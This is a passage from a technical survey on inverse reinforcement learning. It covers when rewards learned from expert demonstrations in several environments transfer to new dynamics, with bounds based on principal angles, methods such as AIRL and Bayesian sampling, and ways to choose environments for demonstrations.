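How different the training environments must be depends on the angle between their shaping subspaces. For two lines through the origin, this is the ordinary angle between them, from 0 to 90 degrees. Two subspaces of dimension m have m principal angles, listed in increasing order. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between two such vectors that are perpendicular to all those already chosen.

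For example, two pages of an open book both contain the spine, so their first principal angle is zero. The second is the angle to which the book is open.

Every shaping subspace contains the constants, so the first principal angle between any two of them is zero and gives no information about the environments. The second angle is positive exactly when the subspaces share only the constants, which is when the rank condition holds. Its size also shows how close the environments come to failing that condition, which the yes-or-no rank test can't show.

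In the two-state world, the second angle between the original environment and the one with β = 0.05 is about 1.9 degrees. It rises to 22 degrees at β = 0.5 and to 36 degrees at β = 0.75, the largest value β can take. If the action alone determines the next state, the angle is about 42 degrees.

Computing the angles requires only the dynamics and the discount factor:

1. For each environment, stack the matrices I − γT(a) for all actions a. The columns of the result span the shaping subspace.
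2. Replace these columns with perpendicular columns of length one that span the same subspace. Call the resulting matrices U₁ and U₂.
3. Compute the singular value decomposition of U₁ᵀU₂. The singular values, from largest to smallest, are the cosines of the principal angles.

If the learner has to estimate the dynamics, its errors carry over to the angles. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the error in the sine of each angle by γ/(1 − γ) × √(|S|/|A|) times the sum of the errors in the two estimated transition matrices. With 36 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this factor is 27, so a small estimated angle may be due entirely to estimation error. The rank test is even more sensitive to these errors, because random errors can give the matrix full rank even when the true environments fail the test.

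### Learning from two dissimilar environments

Suppose the training error is at most ε̂ in both environments and their second principal angle θ₂ is positive. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the learned reward is then ε-transferable to all possible dynamics on the same states and actions, with

ε = ε̂ / ( η σ sin²(θ₂/2) )

The constants η and σ depend on the size of the problem, the range of the rewards and the expert's temperature. For small angles, halving θ₂ quadruples the bound.

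The proof measures how far apart the true and the learned reward are. Subtracting the closest shaping term from their difference leaves the part that affects behaviour. If this visible part has length d, the training error is at least σd²/2 and the transfer error is at most d²/(2η). The argument then has three steps:

1. A training error of at most ε̂ means that the visible part has length at most √(2ε̂/σ) in each training environment. In other words, the difference between the rewards lies within this distance of both shaping subspaces.
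2. Ignoring constants, picture the subspaces as two lines that cross at an angle θ₂. The points within a distance δ of both lines form a diamond around the crossing, and its farthest corners are δ/sin(θ₂/2) away. The difference between the rewards can't be longer than this.
3. In a new environment, the visible part is at most as long as the whole difference. Inserting the length from step 2 into the upper bound d²/(2η) gives the result.

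A small angle makes the diamond long and thin, so a reward can be far from the true one and still close to both lines. This happens in the two-state world, where the true and negated rewards are 2 apart, ignoring constants. The part of this difference that affects behaviour has length 0 in the original environment and about 0.07 in the second (at β = 0.05), but 1.51 in the third.

With more than two experts, the same bound holds if we use the largest second angle among all pairs of environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that the bound may be loose in this case, since it uses only the best pair and ignores what the other environments add. In the earlier example with three discount factors, every second angle is zero, so the pairwise bound is infinite even though the three experts together identify the reward.

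### Learning from one environment and staying close to it

A single expert leaves the reward ambiguous, but the ambiguity may do little damage if the dynamics change only slightly. Suppose the training error is at most ε̂ in the one environment P₀. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the transfer error under any other dynamics P is then at most

(2/η) × max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ_max }

Here θ_max is the largest principal angle between P₀ and P, and D is the greatest distance between any two rewards that the learner considers possible. More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second. The second comes from shaping terms that are invisible in P₀ but visible in P, where their visible length is at most D sin θ_max.

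The largest principal angle is small whenever the transition probabilities are close, but it can also be small when they are far apart. In the two-state world, for example, the change from 0.75 to 0.25 that preserves the shaping subspace leaves all principal angles at zero.

The two theorems favour opposite kinds of environment. At β = 0.05, a learner that has seen only the original environment can use the negated reward in the second one and lose just 0.003. For the same reason, demonstrations from the second environment are poor evidence against the negated reward. If two environments are so similar that a reward learned in one works in the other, the learner gains little information from the second about how the reward will work elsewhere. A learner that knows the target environment in advance can therefore collect demonstrations under dynamics similar to the target's, while one that doesn't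 should use environments that differ from each other.

Some pairs of environments suit neither purpose, because one theorem depends on the second angle and the other on the largest. If the state includes a variable that the expert cannot influence, the second angle is zero and the two-expert theorem gives no guarantee. The largest angle may still be large, in which case a reward learned in one environment may not work in the other.

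### How large the bounds are

For the entropy bonus used so far, known as Shannon entropy, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work out the constants. With H = 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon, the two-expert bound becomes

ε = ε̂ × 2H² D |S| |A|^(2+H) exp(2RH/λ) / ( ν² λ sin²(θ₂/2) )

R is the largest absolute reward, λ the temperature, and ν the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any state. The theorem requires ν to be positive, so every policy has to reach every state. Letting demonstrations start in any state can ensure this, for example.

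The bound grows exponentially with the horizon because, under Shannon entropy, a patient expert may take a bad action with exponentially small probability. Large changes in the reward of such an action then barely change the expert's behaviour, so demonstrations provide little information about that reward. Lowering the temperature has the same effect.

The resulting bound is far too large to use in practice. For the two-state world with β = 0.05, temperature 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, it allows the transfer error to be about 5 × 10²¹ times the training error. The actual ratio for the negated reward in the third environment is about 1,600. Other rewards or dynamics could give a higher ratio, but the gap suggests that the bound is very loose. The theorem for a single expert is also weak here, because with the same constants its second term exceeds the largest possible loss unless the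 angle is below about 0.4 degrees.

With a different measure of randomness, Tsallis entropy, the exponential term disappears and the bound grows with the fifth power of the horizon. Experts with this kind of randomness take bad actions more often, which makes their preferences easier to infer. But a learner can't switch to Tsallis entropy to get a better guarantee, because the kind of randomness is a property of the expert.

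Both theorems give sufficient conditions, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any of the bounds are tight. The formulas are therefore more useful for comparing sets of environments than for predicting transfer error.

### Two experts in a windy grid

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested whether a larger second angle improves transfer in practice. Their agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid of 36 squares. The wind pushes it one square further with probability β, which here is the wind's strength. One expert acted in a north wind and the other in an east wind of the same strength, which was 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. At strength 0.01 the two environments are almost the same, since a demonstration of 100 steps contains about one push.

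The researchers drew ten random rewards, each assigning +1 or −1 to ten square-action pairs. For each reward and wind strength, they generated between one thousand and one million demonstrations per expert and fitted a single reward to both experts. They then trained agents on this reward in two unseen environments. One had a south wind of strength 1. The other had no wind but rotated controls, so that "up" moved the agent right, "right" moved it down, and so on.

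As expected, stronger wind increased the second angle, and a larger angle brought the learned reward closer to the true one and reduced the transfer error in both unseen environments. The improvement was greater with the rotated controls. When the angle was small, the learned reward depended heavily on the random reward used to start the fitting. This fits the long, thin diamond, because the learner stays close to its initial guess in directions that the data hardly constrain.

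The experiment supports the trend the theorem predicts but doesn't confirm its exact form, because stronger wind also changes things other than the angle, such as which squares the experts visit, and the researchers tested only two targets. The reward consists of just 144 numbers, yet Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that the method needs a great many demonstrations to recover it. They attribute this to overfitting, since the method fits the observed frequencies of squares and actions, including their random errors. They suggest describing the reward with fewer parameters.

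### How fast the error falls with more demonstrations

The 2024 paper guarantees a training error of ε̂ if the number of demonstrations per expert is proportional to 1/ε̂². On the 36-square grid with two experts, guaranteeing a per-step error of 0.01 with 95% confidence would take about 25 million demonstrations from each expert, assuming the absolute rewards add up to at most 1. Halving the angle quadruples the transfer bound, so keeping the bound constant would require a quarter of the training error, and therefore sixteen times as many demonstrations.

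The two-state world suggests this is too pessimistic. Halving β there roughly halves the angle, but the learner needs only four times as many visits to tell the true reward from its negative.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a faster rate for a single fixed environment. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the training error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The function the learner minimises is curved around its minimum, so the error in the estimated weights falls as 1/√n, and the training error is roughly proportional to the square of that error. Unlike the 2024 transfer theorems, this result does not require every policy to visit every state.

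For deterministic dynamics and an expert who fits the model, they also prove that no method can beat this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. In that case the squared error in the weights, with each direction weighted by its effect on behaviour, is of order λd/n. Describing the reward with fewer features therefore reduces the number of demonstrations required.

The faster rate holds only once n is large enough, and the threshold is higher if some change in the weights only weakly affects the expert's policy. It reduces the number of demonstrations needed to learn what can be learned from an environment, but does not increase how much can be learned from it.

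Villin and colleagues extend these results to demonstrations from several environments. If the learner cycles through the environments, the bound on the transfer error within the collection is proportional to the number of environments divided by the total number of demonstrations. Choosing the environments more carefully can remove the dependence on their number. Under unseen dynamics, the bound has another term for directions of the reward that affect behaviour under those dynamics but not in any of the training environments. This term does not shrink with more demonstrations, so only a different collection of environments can reduce it.

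Further experiments used randomly generated worlds with 20 states and 5 actions, and used principal angles to control how much the ten training environments differed. When all ten had the same shaping subspace, how the learner spread its demonstrations among them made little difference. As the environments became more diverse, methods that learned from only one environment increasingly plateaued.

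Villin and colleagues measured the worst transfer error across 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations. The table shows their results for two kinds of training set. In the uniform sets, rewards transferred about equally badly between all pairs of environments, while in the uneven sets some pairs were much more alike than others.

| How the learner used the demonstrations | Uniform set | Uneven set |
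|---|---|---|
| Learned a reward, cycling through all ten environments | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Learned a reward from one environment | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Copied the expert's policy from one environment | 0.15 | 0.20 |

In the uniform sets, pooling reduced the worst error to about a sixth of the worst error from a single environment, with the same number of demonstrations. Pooling helped much less in the uneven sets, probably because many of the demonstrations came from environments that gave nearly the same information. A reward learned from one environment did worse than copying the expert, so learning a reward does not by itself improve transfer.

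### Errors in the target's dynamics

All these results assume that the learner can compute the best policy in the target environment once it has a reward, but in practice it may also have to estimate the target's dynamics from data. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for one source environment with expert demonstrations and one target environment where the learner has only a record of transitions, without rewards. They remove the ambiguity in the reward by assuming a fixed value for its average in each state under some chosen policy. A special case is the economists' assumption that the reward of doing nothing is known.

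The obvious method is to estimate the reward in the source and then find the best policy for it in the target. Any fitting error in the source then carries directly into the target's reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve for the source reward and the target values together. Near the solution, this cancels the direct effect of the fitting error, leaving only much smaller, second-order effects. Errors in the estimated dynamics of the two environments still affect both methods, and Hao and colleagues do not claim that the joint method is always better.

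For both methods, the bound on the lost reward falls only as n^(−1/4) when both data sets grow together, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. The main analysis also treats the expert's policy as known, which leaves out the error from estimating it.

Hao and colleagues tested the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 treatment combinations. They changed how patients respond in the target, and gave the learner 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target. At the lowest target temperature, the joint method reduced the mean squared error in the estimated state values in the target from 83.4 to 6.7. The reward lost by the resulting policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, and at the two higher temperatures the improvement was between 1% and 4%. Treatment decisions improved much less than the value estimates did, since a policy depends on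 how the values of the available actions compare.

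## Fitting one reward to demonstrations labelled by environment

A suitable set of environments makes it possible to recover the reward, but the learner still has to compute it from the demonstrations. The most direct methods assume that every demonstration is labelled with the environment it came from, and that the learner either knows the dynamics of each environment or can practise in a simulator of it.

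### One reward, several policies

A reward predicts behaviour only in combination with dynamics. Together they determine the expert's policy. Given the reward and the dynamics, the demonstrations are independent of each other, so their probabilities multiply. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore write the likelihood as a product over environments:

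P(D₁, …, D_K | r) = ∏ₖ ∏₍ₛ,ₐ₎ πₖ(a|s; r)

Here Dₖ is the set of demonstrations from environment k, the inner product runs over the states and actions in Dₖ, and πₖ(a|s; r) is the policy that an expert with reward r follows in that environment. The transition probabilities do not depend on r, so we can leave them out. The factors share one reward but each has its own policy, so the learner has to solve a separate planning problem in every environment whenever it tries a new reward.

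Merging all the demonstrations and treating them as coming from a single environment can destroy the evidence of what the expert prefers, though it would take less computation. Suppose there are two versions of the two-state world in which the action decides the next state. In version A, action 0 leads to state 0 and action 1 to state 1. In version B, the controls are swapped. At temperature 1, an expert who prefers state 1 takes action 1 about 71% of the time in A and 29% of the time in B. If the learner merges equally many steps from both, the expert seems to choose each action half the time. The estimated dynamics are also wrong, because each action appears to lead to state 1 about 71% of the time. The learner would conclude that the choice of action has no effect on the next state, so the merged data would contain no evidence that the expert prefers state 1.

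With labels, the same data identify the reward up to a constant. After 100 steps in each version, the actions from either version are about 9,000 times as likely under the true reward as under a constant reward, and all 200 actions together are about 80 million times as likely. A reward of 0.9 for choosing action 1 in every state fits the demonstrations from version A as well as the true reward does. But it predicts that the expert also takes action 1 about 71% of the time in version B, which the demonstrations from B contradict.

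### Sampling rewards from a posterior

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning multiplies a prior distribution over rewards by the likelihood of the demonstrations, then normalises to get a posterior over rewards given the demonstrations. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(c Q*(s,a)), where Q*(s,a) is the value of taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. Unlike the entropy-regularised expert, this expert ignores the randomness of its own future actions. But its choices again reveal only differences between action values, so demonstrations from one environment still determine the reward only up to potential shaping.

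The learner can also infer c, the expert's degree of optimality, instead of assuming it. But then, as with an unknown temperature, the demonstrations do not determine the scale of the reward, which has to come from the prior.

The posterior rarely has a convenient formula, so the learner draws samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method takes a random walk through the possible rewards and spends more time among the plausible ones. An ordinary walk has to recompute the optimal policy in all M environments for almost every reward it tries. Nakata and Arai (2020), in *Mini-batch Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Dynamics*, reduce this cost by using only N randomly chosen environments at each step:

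1. Start with a random reward R on a grid of possible values, and compute its optimal policy in every environment.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward R̃ on the grid.
3. Draw N of the M environments at random.
4. Check whether the stored policies for these environments are still optimal under R̃. If any is not, recompute the policies for all N.
5. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and move to R̃ if

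(1/M) log( u P(R) / P(R̃) ) < (1/N) Σₙ [ log P(Dₙ|R̃) − log P(Dₙ|R) ]

6. Record the current reward and return to step 2.

The right side is the average improvement in log-likelihood over the chosen environments. The rule is exact when N = M. With a smaller N, the walk only approximates the posterior, because it can accept a poor reward that happens to fit the environments drawn at that step.

Nakata and Arai tested the method on a grid where every square has its own wind direction and the wind overrides the agent's move 30% of the time. With demonstrations from eight environments, the size of the mini-batch (1, 2, 4 or 8) made little difference to how well the learned rewards worked under 100 random wind patterns. They conclude that it is better to collect demonstrations in several environments than in one, even if each provides only a few. (One sentence in their results states that the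 error falls as the number of environments decreases, which contradicts this conclusion and is probably a slip.)

The grid had a single rewarded square and the wind patterns all came from the same distribution, so each environment probably carried similar information. Small mini-batches are riskier when only one or two environments can rule out a wrong reward, because most steps then use no demonstrations from those environments.

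### Matching visit frequencies

The learner can search for a single good reward instead of sampling many. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour minimise the sum of the experts' training errors over all K environments.

This is closely related to maximising the likelihood. For an entropy-regularised expert, λ log π(a|s) equals r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s). If we sum these terms along a demonstration with discounting, the values cancel on average, except for V at the start. This leaves the expert's total reward minus the best achievable total, which includes the entropy bonus. Apart from a term that does not depend on the reward, this difference is the negative of the training error. A reward that makes the expert's choices more likely therefore also makes the expert look closer to optimal.

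The sum of the training errors is a convex function of the reward, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Its slope is also simple. For each state and action, it is the learner's discounted visit frequency minus the expert's, summed over environments. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. In every environment, find a nearly optimal policy for the current reward.
2. Run each policy and record how often it visits each state and action, with later visits counting less.
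3. Subtract the expert's frequencies in the same environment, and add up the differences across environments.
4. Lower the reward where the total is positive and raise it where it is negative. Then project the result back onto the permitted rewards, whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

The final answer is the average of the rewards from all iterations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that on the order of K/ε̂² demonstrations per expert and K²/ε̂² iterations are enough to keep every expert's training error at or below ε̂ with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors in the number of demonstrations. Each iteration solves K reinforcement learning problems, so the total is of order K³/ε̂². Going from two environments to ten multiplies this bound by 125.

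When moves are random, the method can learn a preference from chance variation in the demonstrations. In the original two-state world, the actions have no effect, so no policy can change how often the agent visits state 1. If the demonstrations happen to contain slightly more visits to state 1 than expected, the algorithm raises the reward for state 1 at every iteration. The gap never closes, so only the limit on the size of the reward stops the increase. With slightly fewer visits, the algorithm would learn the opposite preference. The likelihood of the actions does not have this problem, because it takes the visited states as given.

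Villin and colleagues correct the error with a projection that lets the demonstrations from each environment influence only the directions of the reward that affect the expert's policy there. The projection does not depend on the unknown reward, so they can compute it once, before fitting, from the behaviour of a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. The projection has no effect when the dynamics are deterministic, because the transitions then have no chance variation to mislead the learner.

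### Learning the reward with a classifier

A table of visit frequencies is impractical for a robot whose state consists of continuous positions and speeds. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced AIRL, which represents the reward by a neural network and learns it by training a classifier. Given a state, an action and the next state, the classifier estimates the probability that the move came from the expert rather than from the learner's own policy π:

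D(s,a,s′) = exp(f(s,a,s′)) / ( exp(f(s,a,s′)) + π(a|s) )

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γ h(s′) − h(s)

Here g and h are neural networks, where g represents the reward and the terms with h have the form of potential shaping. Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the policy. The learner runs its policy and trains the classifier to tell the resulting moves from the expert's. It then improves the policy using the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is higher for moves that look like the expert's. This reward equals f − log π, so it already includes the entropy bonus.

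If training succeeds, the policy matches the expert's and the classifier can do no better than guess. D is then 1/2 everywhere, so f = log π_E, where π_E is the expert's policy. At temperature 1 and with deterministic moves, an expert with a state-only reward r satisfies

log π_E(a|s) = r(s) + γ V(s′) − V(s)

This has the same form as f, with r in place of g and V in place of h. Fu and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, g recovers the reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant.

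The separation depends on restricting g to the state. If g could also depend on the action, then g = log π_E and h = 0 would fit perfectly. That reward scores each action by how often the expert took it in the training environment, even in environments where the action has different effects. In Fu and colleagues' experiments on random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL with a state-only g recovered the true reward, which worked perfectly under new dynamics. When g also depended on the action, the resulting policy was only slightly better than random under those dynamics.

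### A shared reward with separate shaping terms

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend AIRL to several environments and call the result AIRL-ME. For each environment i, there is a separate policy πᵢ and a separate classifier:

Dᵢ(s,a,s′) = exp(fᵢ(s,s′)) / ( exp(fᵢ(s,s′)) + πᵢ(a|s) )

fᵢ(s,s′) = g(s) + γ hᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s)

All the classifiers share g, which represents the task reward, but each has its own hᵢ, which represents the shaping specific to its environment. In a maze, for example, moving a wall doesn't change the reward for standing on a square, but it changes the square's value by making the goal nearer or farther away, and that change belongs in hᵢ. A single h shared by all environments could not match all their value functions, and some of the mismatch would end up in g.

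One round of training has three steps:

1. Run each policy in its own environment.
2. Train each classifier to tell that policy's moves from the expert's moves in the same environment. The data from all environments update g, but only the data from environment i update hᵢ.
3. Improve each policy by one optimisation step, using the reward from its own classifier.

After the last round, the learner keeps g and discards the shaping networks and the policies. To use the reward in a new environment, it trains a new policy on g.

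Kleine Buening and colleagues make g depend only on the state because an action's effect changes with the dynamics. If "left" moves the agent left in one environment and right in another, a shared reward for "left" makes little sense. But sometimes the action itself matters to the expert. Accelerating uses fuel wherever the car ends up, and a person may prefer gentle movements to violent ones. A state-only reward can account for this only if the state includes the action's consequences, such as the fuel level. The restriction affects one of their own tests, a continuous maze in which the true reward includes a penalty for actions.

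The theory of pooled demonstrations does not require this restriction. Suppose g also depends on the action, the moves are deterministic, and training reaches its optimum in two environments. Then g(s,a) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s) equals log πᵢ(a|s) in both. These are the equations behind the rank condition, so two environments that satisfy it would determine g up to a constant. In a single environment, g can equal the expert's log-probabilities, but a shared g generally cannot equal those from two environments at once. This argument does not show that training with limited data would find this solution reliably.

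Training is already difficult with state-only rewards. Kleine Buening and colleagues found AIRL and similar methods unstable. They averaged the reward networks from the last ten rounds to smooth the result, and found that collecting several demonstrations in each environment also helped.

### When AIRL recovers the reward

The proof by Fu and colleagues that AIRL separates the reward from the value function makes four assumptions:

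- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learner restricts g to the state.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- Chains of links connect all states (the linking condition from the earlier discussion of state-only rewards).

With random moves, the argument fails at two points. First, f cannot equal log π_E, because h(s′) varies with the next state but log π_E(a|s) does not. Fu and colleagues treat f as an estimate of log π_E based on a single sampled next state. Second, links no longer guarantee that the reward is unique, so the argument needs the rank condition that Cao and colleagues later proved for state-only rewards. With several environments, only one has to satisfy that condition, because the shared reward must also fit that environment.

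Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) respond in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to three criticisms of AIRL: that it imitates experts poorly, that its rewards often fail to transfer, and that its proof is unsatisfactory. They attribute much of the poor performance to the algorithm that trains the policy. Using soft actor-critic, which reuses old data and adds an entropy bonus, improved imitation. But they show that this bonus leaves a term in the learned reward that depends on the expert's policy, and therefore on the training dynamics. This is plausible, since the reward that AIRL passes to the policy already contains an entropy bonus. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation, which doesn't add this bonus, and then training the new policy in the target environment with soft actor-critic.

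In reply to the third criticism, Zhang and colleagues replace the linking condition with one on P, the matrix of transition probabilities between states when the agent follows the expert's policy. They claim that AIRL recovers a state-only reward up to a constant if P − I has rank |S| − 1 and the discount factor is close to 1. They support the change with a three-state environment. From the middle state, the agent moves to each of the three states with equal probability, and it can't leave either of the other two once it gets there. All states are linked, but P − I has rank 1, not the required 2.

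The example exposes a weakness of the linking condition, but the proposed replacement is wrong. In the original two-state world, both rows of P are (0.75, 0.25), so P − I has the required rank of 1. Yet the true reward and its negative produce the same behaviour there, and both are state-only. P averages over actions, which discards the differences between their effects, and those differences reveal the expert's preferences. The proof fails because it solves the equations only for the case where the learned and true rewards are equal, although their difference is the unknown.

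Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) use the same condition in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They show that large random transition matrices satisfy it with high probability, and conclude that poor transfer comes from variance in training rather than from AIRL itself. Random dynamics with at least two actions almost always satisfy the correct condition too, which makes AIRL's state-only reward identifiable in those cases. But real environments have structure, and the knight on the chessboard satisfies the condition Zhang and colleagues use even though its reward is ambiguous. Their practical advice on training algorithms does not depend on the faulty condition.

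### Choosing among rewards that fit equally well

When several rewards fit about equally well, the learner needs a rule for choosing one. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods return any reward that fits, even though it may not be the right one. Worst-case methods choose the policy that minimises the largest possible loss over all fitting rewards. This policy can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. Average-case methods minimise the expected loss under some distribution over the fitting rewards.

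The posterior mean is the natural choice for an average-case learner. A fixed policy's total reward is linear in the reward function, so averaging that total over the posterior gives the policy's total under the mean reward. The best policy for the posterior mean therefore has the smallest expected loss in every new environment. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this property to prove that if the smallest achievable expected loss is zero in every available environment, the posterior mean is optimal in all of them.

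Suppose a learner has seen only the original two-state world and assigns equal probability to the true reward and its negative. The mean of the two rewards is zero, so an agent trained on that mean chooses at random. In version A, this agent collects a discounted true reward of about 5.0, compared with 6.9 for the expert and 3.1 for an agent trained on the negated reward. A learner that picked one of the two rewards at random would also collect 5.0 on average, but could end up with 3.1.

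The posterior mean depends on the prior, and a prior that looks neutral can be biased. Lazzati and Metelli consider a uniform distribution over all rewards between −1 and 1. Some policies are optimal for a larger share of these rewards than others, so they get more weight before the expert has acted. Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by bounding the values and the differences between action values instead of the reward. Every policy they consider then gets the same weight in the environment where the expert acts.

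The mean of the fitting rewards under this new prior is called the centroid. For an entropy-regularised expert in one environment, every reward that fits has the form λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]. The limits on v are symmetric around zero, so the v terms average to zero, and the centroid is λ log π(a|s). The learner can estimate this from how often the expert takes each action in each state, without knowing the dynamics or solving any planning problem.

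But AIRL learns this same reward when g may depend on the action, and Fu and colleagues warn that it is tied to the training dynamics. In version A, the centroid rewards action 1 instead of state 1. An agent trained on it in version B, where the controls are swapped, takes action 1 about 71% of the time and mostly ends up in state 0. It loses 3.8, as much as an agent trained on the negated reward. In Lazzati and Metelli's grid with reversed controls, agents also tended to repeat the expert's actions. An unbiased average over the fitting rewards cannot replace the missing evidence from a second environment.

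Their formula also does not apply directly to pooled demonstrations. With two environments, the learner should average only over rewards that explain both experts, and the log-probabilities from one environment usually do not explain the expert in the other. The learner can still approximate the posterior mean by sampling.

A simpler rule is to find the part of the reward that the demonstrations cannot determine, using the projection used by Villin and colleagues, and set that part to zero. However, the result depends on how the features are scaled, because rescaling a feature changes which rewards count as small.

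Prior knowledge about the structure of the reward can also guide the choice. Shehab and colleagues have the learner pick the least complex reward that explains the policy exactly. One measure of complexity is how often the reward changes. Another is for rewards that are combinations of a few unknown features at every time. If each column of a matrix is the reward at one time, the rank of the matrix is the number of features needed. Minimising the rank is hard in general, so they replace it with a convex approximation.

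*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to experts who perform many tasks in the same environment. The method first fits a shared model of all their policies, then finds a small set of basis functions from which it can build every task's reward. It needs no model of the training dynamics, but planning in the target environment requires the target's dynamics. Keeping the set small does not alone rule out potential shaping, because adding the same shaping term to every task's reward requires at most one more basis function, and none if the existing functions can already express the term.

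### Computing costs

Planning takes up most of the computing time in most of these methods. The table compares the planning needed for each reward update.

| Method | Planning for each new reward | Access to the training environments |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian sampling with M environments | Up to M optimal policies | Known dynamics |
| Mini-batch sampling (Nakata and Arai) | Up to N optimal policies, with N as low as 1 | Known dynamics |
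| Visit frequencies (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | K nearly optimal policies | Simulator |
| AIRL-ME (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | One policy improvement step per environment | Simulator |
| Centroid (Lazzati and Metelli), one environment only | None | Demonstrations only |

Each AIRL-ME update takes little computation because it improves the existing policies slightly instead of solving each environment from scratch. The policies are therefore not optimal for the current reward during training, so the guarantees for the visit-frequency method do not apply. The total computation can still be large if the learner also chooses its environments by testing candidate rewards in them. Five rounds of such choices on simulated robots took Kleine Buening and colleagues between half a day and a full day on one machine.

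Villin and colleagues suggest as future work training a single policy that takes the dynamics as an input, instead of a separate policy for each environment. Methods for demonstrations without environment labels use a similar idea, but have to infer the input from the demonstrations.

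## Choosing the environments in which to collect demonstrations

Changing an environment is often much easier than having an expert demonstrate a task in it. A robotics lab can change the mass or friction of an object, for example, but Villin and colleagues point out that every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Amin and Singh mention a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse and can rearrange its maze at will. In such settings, the learner has to decide which dynamics the expert should face next.

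Most earlier work on active learning kept the environment fixed and let the learner query the expert's action in particular states. The answers improve the learner's estimate of the expert's policy, but even a perfect estimate would not determine the shaping terms of that environment.

### Experts who reveal their whole policy

Amin and Singh assume that each experiment reveals the complete policy of an expert who always acts optimally. If the learner can choose any dynamics for the given states and actions, the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy.

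Amin and colleagues give a short proof of this for a variant they call repeated inverse reinforcement learning. Each task comes with a known reward, such as a bonus for parking successfully, and the expert maximises the sum of this known reward and an unknown one that is the same in every task. The unknown reward might stand for courtesy towards other drivers. It lies between −1 and 1 in every state, and the learner sets it to 0 in one reference state, since behaviour cannot reveal an added constant. The proof uses a very simple environment:

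1. In every state except the reference state, one action stays put and the other moves to the reference state. The reference state is permanent.
2. The learner sets the known reward in each state and observes the expert's policy.
3. If the expert stays in a state, the known and unknown rewards there add up to at least 0. If the expert leaves, they add up to at most 0.
4. The learner adjusts the known reward in each state to halve the range of possible values, and repeats.

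This is a binary search in all states at once, so the number of tasks does not depend on the number of states. Seven tasks are enough to find every reward to within 0.01.

The dynamics in this proof never change, but Amin and colleagues note that a slightly longer proof changes only the environment and doesn't need known rewards. Suppose, for instance, that the learner knows the best and worst states. It can offer the expert a choice between staying in a third state forever and a lottery that leads permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst with probability 1 − p. The value of p at which the expert switches shows where the third state's reward lies between those of the other two.

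The search is needed because this expert gives only a yes-or-no answer in each state, whereas an entropy-regularised expert would also show how strong each preference is.

In practice, learners can rarely choose the dynamics freely. For a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh use a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the environment expected to reveal the most about the reward. An environment reveals less when the learner already knows more, and greedy selection is close to optimal for problems with such diminishing returns. Amin and Singh prove that their rule is near-optimal up to logarithmic factors.

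Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that cannot choose its tasks. Tasks arrive in any order, perhaps the worst possible one, and the learner proposes a policy for each. If the policy falls short of the expert's by more than ε, this counts as a mistake and the expert demonstrates. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and bases its policy on the one at the centre. Each mistake shows which half of the ellipsoid contains the true reward, so the learner discards the other half and draws a new ellipsoid around what remains.

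With d unknown rewards, this procedure makes at most 2d(d+1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes. For ten states, including the reference state, and a tolerance of 0.1 per step, the bound is about 860. Some dependence on the number of states is unavoidable because each task may involve the reward of only one state. Amin and colleagues prove that any method can be forced to make on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

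A learner can make few mistakes without having found the reward. For example, if it faces the same task every day, it can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, even though many rewards remain possible.

These results assume that each demonstration reveals the expert's whole policy, or at least how often it visits each state. Amin and colleagues relax this assumption by having the expert demonstrate a single trajectory, starting from the state where the learner went wrong. The learner then has to average over a batch of mistakes before each update, which raises the bound by a factor of roughly 1/ε².

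### Choosing the environment with the largest regret

Kleine Buening and colleagues start from a few trajectories and a posterior distribution over rewards. Their idea is to send the expert to the environment where the learner expects its current knowledge to serve it worst. If the true reward were R, an agent following policy π under dynamics T would lose

ℓ_R(T, π) = (best total reward under R and T) − (total reward of π under R and T)

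The learner does not know R, so it averages this loss over its posterior. The result is the Bayesian regret of π under T. The learner would of course use the policy with the smallest regret, so the environment to choose is the one where even that policy has a large regret:

max over T of min over π of E[ ℓ_R(T, π) ]

This quantity is called the maximin Bayesian regret. The inner minimum is easy to find because, as explained earlier, the best policy for the posterior mean has the smallest expected loss.

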